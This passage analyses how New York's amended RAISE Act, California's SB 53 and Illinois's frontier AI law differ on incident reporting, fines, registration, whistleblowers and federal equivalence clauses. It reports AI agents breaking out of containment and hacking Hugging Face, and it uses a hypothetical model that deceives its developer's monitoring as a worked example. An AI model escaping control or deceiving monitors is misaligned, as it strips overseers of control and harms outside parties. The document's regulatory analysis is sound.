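Each attorney general also chooses which cases to bring. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Office of the Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). If that case produces a ruling on wording the two laws share, New York's courts could disagree with it.

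Days later, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will enforce state AI laws and investigate potential harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). In *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, James (2026) listed data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the unit's concerns. Much of that is ordinary consumer protection, so the unit may have to divide its attention between frontier models and other cases, though a short announcement is weak evidence of its priorities.

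The two states could apply the definition of a critical safety incident differently, and a case has already raised the question. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). When told of the law's limits in this case, Wiener, its author, said Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill.

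California's answer makes sense if a catastrophic risk "materializes" only when the damage passes 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the definition of an incident refers only to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". New York's DFS office could decide that the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack materializes when the attack happens, even if it does little harm. The strict reading is more natural, because the casualty and damage figures are part of the definition of a catastrophic risk. But the looser reading would give the state much earlier warning, which was the purpose of the June 2025 bill's reporting rule.

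The laws are also unclear about companies that modify other developers' models. Suppose a business fine-tunes an openly available model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The original training run counts toward the threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have "used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and this business used very little. It is probably not a frontier developer, because otherwise the state would require transparency reports from many ordinary companies. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them.

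Judges will also read the shared passages alongside different surrounding text. California's legislature, unlike New York's, instructed courts to construe SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes. SB 53 also has a second definition of a critical safety incident, in its whistleblower chapter, which covers stolen weights if the theft leads to property damage. A California judge can therefore infer that lawmakers deliberately left property damage out of the theft category in the reporting rule. New York's law has no second definition to compare, but the words "death or bodily injury" are clear enough that the result should be the same.

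Some of New York's edits loosen the protection of confidential reports. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". The DFS office must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict them to staff "authorized to know". When sharing reports with other agencies, California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while the DFS office "may consider" them. This gives a company worried about leaks some reason to write its New York summaries more guardedly.

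California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the framework's ten topics, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This is the New York sponsors' best-known change of wording, and it could matter most for third-party assessments. A company that uses no outside assessors could tell California that its approach is to rely on its own staff. New York's attorney general could argue that such a company can't describe in detail how it handles third-party assessments. A court might disagree, since a duty to describe a practice is an indirect way to require one.

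For most topics, the effect is likely to be smaller. California also requires companies to implement and comply with their frameworks, and a court there might demand specifics anyway, because nobody can tell whether a company has kept a vague promise. A New York court might find the frameworks that companies already publish detailed enough. But if developers write a single framework for both states, it will have to meet New York's standard, and any specific commitments they add for New York will then be enforceable in California too.

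## Where New York and California still differ

The table compares the amended RAISE Act with SB 53 as California enacted it in September 2025. The last column gives the simplest way for a large developer to comply with both.

| Subject | New York | California | Complying with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred | 15 days after the developer discovers it | Report to both states within 72 hours |
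| Incident posing imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | Meet the shared deadline |
| Maximum fines | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation | No extra duty, but the fines add up |
| Registration | Disclosure statement, list of owners and a share of the DFS office's costs; $1,000 a day for not filing | None | File and pay in New York |
| Regulator's power to write rules | Broad | Limited to recognizing federal reporting standards | Follow any rules New York adds |
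| Whistleblowers | General labor law only | A dedicated chapter | Offer California's procedures to all staff |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, unless the DFS office agrees to another schedule | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Use a schedule New York accepts |
| Territory | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No stated limit | Check each model's links to New York |
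| University research | Exempt at New York institutions | No exemption | Does not affect companies |
| Federal contracts that conflict with the law | No clause | SB 53 yields | Seek legal advice before signing |
| Local rules on catastrophic risk | No clause | SB 53 overrides those adopted since January 1, 2025 | Watch for local rules in New York |

New York added a regulator, a registration system and a much shorter deadline, but little that would change how a company tests or secures its models. It is therefore fair for the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) to call some of New York's provisions "a marked departure", and for the law firm Davis Polk to advise developers to reuse the compliance work they have already done for California.

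### Reporting deadlines

Both states ask for the same four facts about a critical safety incident: its date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The states differ in how long the developer has to report and in what event starts that period.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and engineers notice at once. The episode meets the statutory definition because it happened outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it poses no imminent danger. The developer must report it to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and to California by Tuesday, March 16.

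The gap could be wider if the company isn't sure what it has seen. If the engineers notice the deception on Monday, the company might take another week to conclude that it raised the risk enough to count as an incident. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so the company could argue that they began on March 8, which would move the deadline to March 23. New York's deadline would still be March 4 if Monday's facts were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

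A company would have only a weak argument for counting from the later of New York's two starting points, even though they are joined by "or". It will nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so counting from the later point would leave the reasonable-belief starting point with almost no effect.

The main drawback of New York's rule is that companies must report before they have finished investigating. Both laws make this easier by allowing companies to amend their reports. A company that sends its New York report to California on the same day also meets California's deadline, so it has to report faster but doesn't have to write two different reports.

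The two laws have the same rule for the most urgent cases. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering the risk. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency instead of the office that handles routine reports.

A reporting deadline of three days instead of fifteen could matter a great deal in a fast-moving attack. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to Hugging Face's account, reported by KQED. Officials who learn of such an attack within three days have a better chance of warning other potential targets.

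But California did not require a report of the hack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* found that similar breakouts disclosed by Anthropic and Meta days later did not trigger SB 53 either. The Institute for Law & AI considered it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law. New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents outside the definition the state shares with California.

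### Penalties

Each state's attorney general can seek fines from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. In both states, the fine depends on how serious the violation is. New York's maximum fine triples after the first violation, while California's stays the same.

If a developer commits three violations in each state, the maximum totals are:

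- **California:** $1 million + $1 million + $1 million = $3 million
- **New York:** $1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million
- **New York under the June 2025 bill:** $10 million + $30 million + $30 million = $70 million

The same conduct could break both laws, and neither law prevents the other state from collecting, so the developer could owe $10 million in all. New York's total assumes that the second and third violations count as "subsequent" even if the attorney general brings all three in a single lawsuit. The law doesn't define "subsequent," so a developer could argue that a violation qualifies only if it comes after a court has ruled on an earlier one, which would reduce New York's total to $3 million.

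These are small sums for the companies involved. A $7 million penalty is 1.4% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the bottom of the "large" category, and would be a negligible share for the biggest developers.

A public accusation may worry companies more than the fine. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI publicly disputed this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported. If companies comply mainly to protect their reputations, the difference between $3 million and $7 million won't change their behavior much.

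Unlike SB 53, New York's law has a clause on blaming others for a harm. The difference is minor because most violations of either law consist of a missing document, a misleading statement or a broken promise, and the developer is responsible for those no matter who caused the harm.

### Registration and fees

New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the DFS office's costs. California has no such requirement. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes.

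The statement must give the developer's legal and trading names, main address, New York offices, three contacts and major owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the list of owners must include everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is someone who enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. For publicly traded companies, the cutoff is 50%, so most will have little or nothing to report.

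The ownership rule therefore mainly affects private AI companies with large outside investors. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the information changes materially. A company that frequently raises money may have to update its filing after each round.

The DFS office must publish the names of the developers that have filed disclosure statements, without their contact details. The clause that exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from New York's public records law doesn't mention disclosure statements. A company that wanted to keep the owners listed in its statement confidential would have to rely on that law's general exemptions.

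The fee could cost developers more than the paperwork, which gives them reason to care about the office's budget. New York will divide the full cost of running the program among a handful of large developers in "pro rata shares", but the law doesn't specify whether the shares will be equal or based on revenue or some other measure. As a hypothetical example, if the program cost $8 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would owe $1 million a year, as much as the maximum fine for a first violation.

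After notice and a hearing, the DFS office can itself impose a civil penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file, or that files false information and doesn't correct it. The office can also recover unpaid fees. The larger fines require the attorney general to go to court.

As written, the registration rule bars developers from operating without a filing, but the law provides only for money penalties and gives no express power to shut down an unregistered developer. The attorney general could probably also sue for up to $1 million, because a disclosure statement is a document the law requires developers to transmit. In what looks like a drafting error, the penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines. A judge would most likely read this as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

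### The power to write rules

The DFS office can adopt regulations to carry out the law. It may also consider new reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The law gives examples, such as requiring developers to provide more information after an incident or to send their safety frameworks directly to the office. Davis Polk points out that the office would have to give notice and take public comments before adopting rules.

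In California, SB 53 lets Cal OES write regulations only to recognize federal reporting standards. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year and recommend updates, which the legislature would have to pass.

This difference could grow the most, because New York can add duties without a new vote in the legislature. Governor Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). But the DFS office would have trouble imposing one under this law. A shutdown switch is neither a report nor a publication, and the law contains no shutdown duty for a regulation to implement. The chapter amendment also removed the June 2025 bill's general requirement for appropriate safeguards, which suggests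 that lawmakers did not mean to leave the matter to the regulator.

California may soon catch up. The same month, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His order cannot by itself give Cal OES powers it lacks under SB 53, so the two statutes still differ, but agencies may have authority to regulate AI under other laws.

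### Whistleblowers

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code for people who work on the most serious AI risks. Frontier developers may not retaliate against these "covered employees" for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

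SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team should qualify, but a salesperson who overhears something alarming probably would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place.

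Employees who do qualify have strong protections. In court, they have to show only that their report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Employees who win can recover attorney's fees. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

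Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in them.

New York's law has no equivalent chapter, so workers there depend on general labor law. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law prohibits retaliation against workers who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not safety is part of their job. Workers must make a good-faith effort to raise the problem with their employer before going to a public body, except in some cases, such as imminent and serious danger.

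Assembly Member Bores's argument that existing labor law already covered most of the same conduct is therefore reasonable. Section 740 protects a broader group of people than California's AI chapter does, but it does not require an anonymous internal channel or monthly updates, or place California's heavy burden of proof on the employer. Those missing protections matter most to someone on a safety team who suspects a problem but cannot yet prove it. A company that has built the channel for its California staff could easily open it to New York employees, but New York does not require this.

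### Summaries of internal risks

The two laws differ on who can change the usual three-month schedule for these summaries. In California, a developer that wants to send them once a year can do so by notifying Cal OES in writing, as long as that schedule is reasonable. In New York, the three-month schedule applies until the DFS office agrees to the developer's request for a different one.

Cooley describes the two provisions as matching, but New York's office must agree to a developer's schedule, which gives it leverage. For example, it could accept a yearly schedule on the condition that the developer promise fuller summaries. California, by contrast, would have to show that a schedule was unreasonable. A developer's simplest option is to get New York's approval first and then give California the same schedule.

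New York can also share internal-use summaries more widely. SB 53's sharing clause covers incident reports and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention these summaries. New York's DFS office may pass both these summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the company. Seeing the summaries could give the attorney general a better chance of spotting a broken promise, though it may also make companies more careful about what they put in writing.

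A few other differences affect the agencies more than developers. Cal OES must produce its first annual incident report by January 1, 2027, a year before New York's first report is due. The New York office must also include in its report any changes to the law that it recommends. SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which has no counterpart in New York's law. The two states also differ slightly in how they handle reports made under federal standards.

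### Territory and universities

Unlike New York's law, which requires some link to the state, SB 53 has no express geographic limit. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests that SB 53 may therefore reach beyond California. Cooley is more cautious, noting that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

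The difference in geographic scope hardly matters for a chatbot available across the country, because the model operates in both states. It matters more for an unreleased model. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only there, New York's law would not apply. California's text might seem to cover the model, but a court could well refuse to apply it to conduct with so little connection to California.

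The harder case is a company that trains a model in California and lets engineers in its Manhattan office use it remotely. The DFS office could argue that the model operates partly in New York, and the company could reply that the model runs only on servers elsewhere. If the company is right, New York would not be entitled to summaries of the risks from the model's internal use, or even to a report if the model escaped the company's control. This uncertainty matters because a company's most capable models may be unreleased.

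New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. SB 53 has no such exemptions. The difference is mostly theoretical for now, since few universities could afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. If one did, California could treat it as a large frontier developer, because a large private university can take in well over $500 million a year, enough to meet the revenue test. New York's exemption would not cover an out-of-state university that offered a model in New York.

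### Local rules

SB 53 overrides any rule on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk that a California city, county or local agency adopted on or after January 1, 2025. S8828 has no similar clause, so New York City could try to add its own reporting rules to the state's. A developer could argue that the state law implicitly bars such rules, but a court would have to agree.

### Do any of the duties conflict?

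Where the two laws now impose different duties on developers, those duties are cumulative, meaning that a company can meet both by following the stricter one. They do not conflict, because complying with one never means violating the other. A company can report within 72 hours in both states, register in New York, follow California's whistleblower rules everywhere, and send its summaries on a schedule that New York has approved. The laws' different fines, exemptions and territorial limits affect who must comply and what a violation costs, but they do not create competing duties.

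The two laws are unlikely to conflict, partly because they mostly require companies to disclose things and prohibit very little. A disclosure duty in one state can conflict with the other state's law only if that law forbids the disclosure. SB 53 mainly prohibits misleading statements and retaliation, so even a demanding new reporting rule from New York would probably give companies more work without conflicting with California's law.

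The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argued in January, before the rewrite became law, that New York's approach would create "more friction, not more coherence". Developers do face some friction, because they must deal with a second regulator, pay a second set of costs and act much faster after an incident. But a company can handle all of this by adding steps to the program it already runs for California.

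New York's law is more likely than California's to conflict with a federal contract. A contract might, for example, forbid a developer to tell anyone outside the federal agency about failures of the model it supplies. If the model then deceived the developer's monitoring in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, the developer could withhold the report from California, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. New York's law has no such exception, so the developer would have to break either that law or the contract. New York does allow redactions for national security, but only in documents that developers publish, not in incident reports to the DFS office.

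Such cases should be rare, because both laws exclude risks from the federal government's own lawful activity. The developer might also avoid New York's duty by showing that federal law overrides it, especially if the contract protected classified information. But it would have to argue this under the general rules of preemption, while in California it could rely on the statute itself.

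## The equivalence clauses and what they recognize

From January 2027, a developer that has a critical safety incident must report it to both states, and a federal reporting rule could add a third recipient and a third deadline. Lawmakers in both states prepared for this with an equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal standard the state has recognized.

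### How a federal standard replaces the state's rule

The two clauses are nearly identical. California's is in section 22757.13(h) to (j) of the text that the California Legislature passed, and New York's is in section 1422, subdivisions 8 to 10, of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both work in five steps:

1. The state agency (Cal OES or the DFS office) adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the document must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to the state.
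2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the agency.
3. The developer then counts as complying with the state's reporting rule, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the agency revokes the designation. The agency must revoke it if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

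New York also requires developers that choose this route to send the DFS office a copy of each federal incident report when they send the original. The state's public-records exemption for incident reports should cover these copies, because developers submit them under the same section.

California does not ask for copies of federal reports, so Cal OES might never learn of an incident that a developer reported only to the federal government. Its yearly public report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it could miss some. The attorney general would depend on federal officials, the press or a whistleblower to learn that a developer had missed a federal deadline.

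Neither agency has to designate anything. Both laws say the agency "may" adopt such a regulation, so a developer that wants to avoid reporting twice can ask for one but has no right to it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* describes California's clause as a safe harbor. That is fair as long as the developer meets the federal standard, but a developer that opts in and misses that standard can be worse off than if it had not opted in. For example, if New York designated a federal rule with a 48-hour deadline, a developer that had opted in and reported an incident after 60 hours would break New York law, even though the report would meet the state's ordinary 72-hour deadline.

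A developer that must obey the 48-hour rule anyway might accept that risk to simplify its reporting. The choice is harder if the federal standard is only guidance. Both clauses let the agency designate guidance documents, which are often voluntary. A developer that opted in to such guidance would turn voluntary advice into a duty that a state attorney general could enforce.

The laws are less clear about which violations can be fined. Both penalty clauses cover a large developer that fails to report an incident as the reporting section requires, which should include filing a federal report late. But a federal standard might require something else, such as preserving the model's activity logs. Failing to do that would violate the state law, but it might not be one of the violations for which the attorney general can seek a fine.

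### Incident reports only, and federal standards only

The clauses cover a small part of each law. Even if a federal rule on safety frameworks matched the states' requirements word for word, developers would still have to produce their own frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks for California and New York. New York's registration and fees would not change either.

The two legislatures used different wording to reach this result. In California, following the federal standard satisfies "this section," meaning the section on incident reporting. New York moved the duty to submit summaries of internal risks into its reporting section, so if it had copied California's phrase, a developer could have argued that reporting incidents to a federal agency also excused it from sending the summaries. New York's clause avoids this by applying only to subdivision 3, which contains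 just the incident-reporting rules.

SB 53 has one other provision for adjusting to changes in federal law. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, it must follow any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. This could bring SB 53's coverage closer to that of a future federal law, but only if the legislature adopted the recommendation.

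Neither state recognizes the other's reporting rule. A developer that reports an incident to Cal OES still has to report it to the DFS office, and the duties in both laws apply in addition to those under other laws. New York had good reason not to accept California's slower rule, but California has less reason to refuse New York's, because it could accept a copy of any report filed in New York and usually get the information sooner than its own law requires.

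The lack of mutual recognition adds little work for developers, since the two states ask for the same four facts. It matters more if one state learns something that the other needs to know. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That could help officials spot a danger sooner, but developers would still have to file in each state.

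State lawmakers can also look beyond federal standards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would treat a developer as meeting its safety-protocol and transparency requirements if the developer agreed to follow the European Union's safety and security rules. An agreement with a federal agency could also suffice. Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill.

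### Illinois's broader clause

Governor JB Pritzker signed that bill, SB 315, in July 2026. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that lawmakers modeled it on the California and New York laws, and that Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". If a similar federal law passed, Illinois's equivalence clause could excuse developers from far more than incident reporting.

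Under the equivalence clause in section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with "this Act", to the extent that it meets the standard. The Act requires developers to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits, so federal compliance could satisfy those duties too.

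In return, Illinois requires more of the federal standard. As in the other two states, the standard's incident-reporting rules must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The standard must also address catastrophic risk in a way substantially equivalent to the Act's and require large developers to undergo comparable independent audits. It must meet all three conditions, so even a strict federal rule would not qualify if it dealt only with incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also treats reporting, risk mitigation and audits as joint requirements.

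| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency designate a standard that qualifies? | No | No | Yes |
| How the agency designates it | By regulation | By regulation | On its website |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits |
| State duties it can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially any duty in the Act |
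| Must developers send the state copies of federal reports? | No | Yes | No |

Illinois's Emergency Management Agency, which administers the Act, "shall" designate qualifying standards after consulting the attorney general. If the agency ignored a suitable federal law, developers would have a better argument than they would in California or New York. The agency would still decide whether the law was equivalent, so it would keep much of the control.

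The phrase "this Act" could also cause disputes. The Act has its own registration fee and whistleblower protections, and a developer might argue that following the federal standard excused it from those too. But a judge would probably read "to the extent" as limiting the exemption to subjects the federal standard addresses, because otherwise a federal law that didn't cover whistleblowers could remove their protection in Illinois.

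### What if the federal deadline were seven days?

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within seven days of discovering them, and used the states' definition of an incident and their 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Cal OES could designate this rule, because its seven-day deadline is stricter than California's fifteen-day one. The DFS office would have difficulty justifying a designation, because seven days is 168 hours, more than twice New York's limit, and hard to call "substantially equivalent".

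In the earlier example, a model deceives its developer's monitoring at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, without posing an imminent danger. The developer would have to report the incident to New York by 9 a.m. on March 4, to the federal agency by March 8, and to California by March 16. If Cal OES had designated the federal rule and the developer had opted in, the federal report would also satisfy California's requirement, and the developer would file two reports instead of three. That would save the developer very little work, because it would already have written up the incident for New York.

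A 72-hour federal rule could qualify in both states. The developer would report to the federal agency by March 4, send the DFS office a copy, and send California nothing. If Illinois law also applied, the developer would need to file there too, unless the federal law included Illinois's risk and audit requirements.

A federal rule would have to match more than the number of hours. If its reporting period began only after the company had formally confirmed the incident, rather than at reasonable belief as in New York, the company could take much longer to report. A 72-hour rule would also fall short in both states if it had no faster deadline for imminent danger or did not cover models that deceive their developers.

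Neither law explains whether a federal standard can make up for a weakness in one area by being stricter in another. If the seven-day rule also covered dangerous incidents in which nobody was hurt, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face that California did not consider reportable, the DFS office might see it as better protection overall. But designating the rule would give developers seven days to report incidents that New York now requires them to report in three. The office would have good reason to refuse, since it could welcome the additional federal reports and still keep its own deadline.

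### No federal standard to recognize yet

No state appears to have designated a federal standard by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (September 2026) discusses designation only as a possibility. Cal OES has had the power to designate a standard since January. New York's law is not yet in force, and Spangler reported that Governor Hochul did not announce the DFS office's first full-time hire until September.

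The larger obstacle is that no suitable federal standard seems to exist. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and Morrison Foerster still described comparable federal agency rules as a possibility.

One such rule could come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The next day, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the commission would begin proceedings, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025).

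Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* reports that the attorneys general, including California's, argued that a range of state AI laws had nothing to do with limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks. Even if a court agreed that the FCC could not preempt state AI laws, an FCC standard might still be useful to developers, because a state agency could choose to recognize the standard's reporting rules.

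The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is closer to what the states require. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

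The bill closely resembles the state laws. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that analyzes legislation, it sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its critical safety incidents include stolen model weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the main elements of the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. If Congress borrows the states' definitions, state agencies will find it easier to call the result equivalent. The bill's audits might even meet Illinois's requirements.

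But the FRONTIER Act would probably make the equivalence clauses unnecessary. It would preempt state laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. If neither California nor New York could require a report, developers would not need either state to accept a federal one instead. A Senate draft from September 2026 would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

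The clauses would be most useful under a federal law that set a reporting standard and left state laws in place, or under agency guidance with no preemptive force. These two proposals in Congress take a different approach.

### Do the clauses make implied preemption less likely?

If Congress passed a frontier AI law that did not mention state laws, developers could still argue that it implicitly preempted them. Morrison Foerster says the equivalence clauses weaken this argument and "may offer a safety valve", because state officials can reduce the overlap between state and federal rules without waiting for their legislatures to amend the law.

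This is most convincing when a developer claims that a state rule obstructs Congress's purpose. Suppose Congress created a 72-hour federal reporting system to spare companies from filing several reports during an emergency. If the DFS office had designated that system, developers would only have to send New York a copy of a report they had already written. A court would have little reason to think that this defeated Congress's purpose.

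The equivalence clauses help avoid a conflict with federal law only if the federal rule is about as strict as the state's or stricter. But courts are more likely to find a conflict when Congress has deliberately chosen a looser rule. For example, Congress might give companies seven days to report an incident so that they could investigate first, because it thought hasty reports would mislead officials. New York could not readily designate that rule, so its 72-hour deadline would remain, and developers could argue that the deadline undermined Congress's choice.

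A similar problem arose in *Geier v. American Honda*, where the plaintiffs sued Honda for not installing an airbag even though federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. An equivalence clause like New York's would not have resolved the conflict, because it does not defer to a federal standard substantially weaker than the state's.

Another kind of conflict arises when nobody can obey both state and federal law. This should be rare for reporting rules, since a company can usually send reports to two governments, but it would happen if a federal law required developers to keep their incident reports secret from the states. California's clause could resolve that conflict if Cal OES designated the federal law, because developers would no longer have to send California anything. New York's clause could not, because it requires a copy of the federal report.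 Requiring copies would keep New York's regulators better informed, but in this situation it would also make the state's law more vulnerable to preemption.

The equivalence clauses would not help if a court found that federal regulation left states no room to regulate frontier AI. That question depends on what Congress did, and a state cannot change the answer by offering to accept compliance with federal rules.

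The rule that a breach of the federal standard also violates state law could even hurt the states' defense against preemption. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona penalty for breaking federal immigrant-registration rules, holding that Congress had left no room for even complementary state regulation of that subject. A state law can therefore be preempted even if it matches a federal standard exactly, though the case is only a loose guide to AI because federal power over immigration is unusually strong. A developer could make a similar argument against a New York fine for missing a federal deadline, especially if federal officials had decided not to punish the delay. New York could answer that the developer had chosen to be held to the federal standard under state law.

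The firm acknowledges that state officials would have broad discretion over what qualifies. This weakens its argument, because the clauses give developers no relief until an agency designates a federal law. If Congress passed a reporting law, developers would have to file both federal and state reports while Cal OES and the DFS office decided whether to designate it. Developers could argue in court that a national system should not depend on the approval of an emergency agency in California and a financial regulator in New York. The states' position would be much stronger if both agencies designated the federal law promptly.

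Even then, California and New York would have protected only their incident-reporting rules. A developer could still argue that a federal law on safety frameworks displaced the states' framework requirements, and neither state's clause would provide a way to reduce that overlap. Illinois would be in a better position, as long as the federal law also required audits.

The firm rightly limits its claim to implied preemption, because an equivalence clause cannot survive a federal law that expressly bars the duty it modifies. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. New York's law has no such provision, but the Supremacy Clause produces the same result.

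A state might try to save part of its clause by arguing that it was only enforcing the federal standard. That would probably achieve little, because a developer could withdraw its declaration and leave the state with only the reporting duty that Congress had barred it from enforcing.

The clauses could become useful again if the ban were temporary. The Obernolte and Trahan draft that Roll Call covered proposed preempting state laws for three years. If a ban like that expired while a federal reporting rule stayed in force, the state duties would return, and developers could ask the agencies to recognize the federal rule instead.

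## Whether the laws stay aligned as states and regulators add rules

New York's law closely matched California's when Governor Hochul signed the chapter amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as "identical". The required topics are the same, though the wording differs slightly. The laws will stay aligned if a company that complies with one can keep using the same documents and procedures for the other as both change.

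The two laws can diverge because New York copied California's definitions into its own code instead of referring to California's. If California changes its computing threshold, New York's stays at 10^26 operations until New York's legislature changes it too. The laws can also diverge if states or regulators add duties without changing the shared text. Illinois has already added duties, New York has given a regulator the power to do so, and officials in both California and New York have proposed much larger additions.

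### What Illinois copied and what it added

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) uses "the same core regulatory template" as the two earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed has the same thresholds for frontier models, large frontier developers and catastrophic risk, the same four kinds of critical safety incident, and the same ten framework topics in the same order.

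Illinois's drafters seem to have worked from both laws. The Illinois law uses California's verb in requiring developers to describe how they "approach" the ten topics, and it includes the two "encouraged, but not required" sentences that New York cut. But its reporting deadline, registration system and fines follow New York's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek them.

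| Subject | Closest model | What Illinois changed |
|---|---|---|
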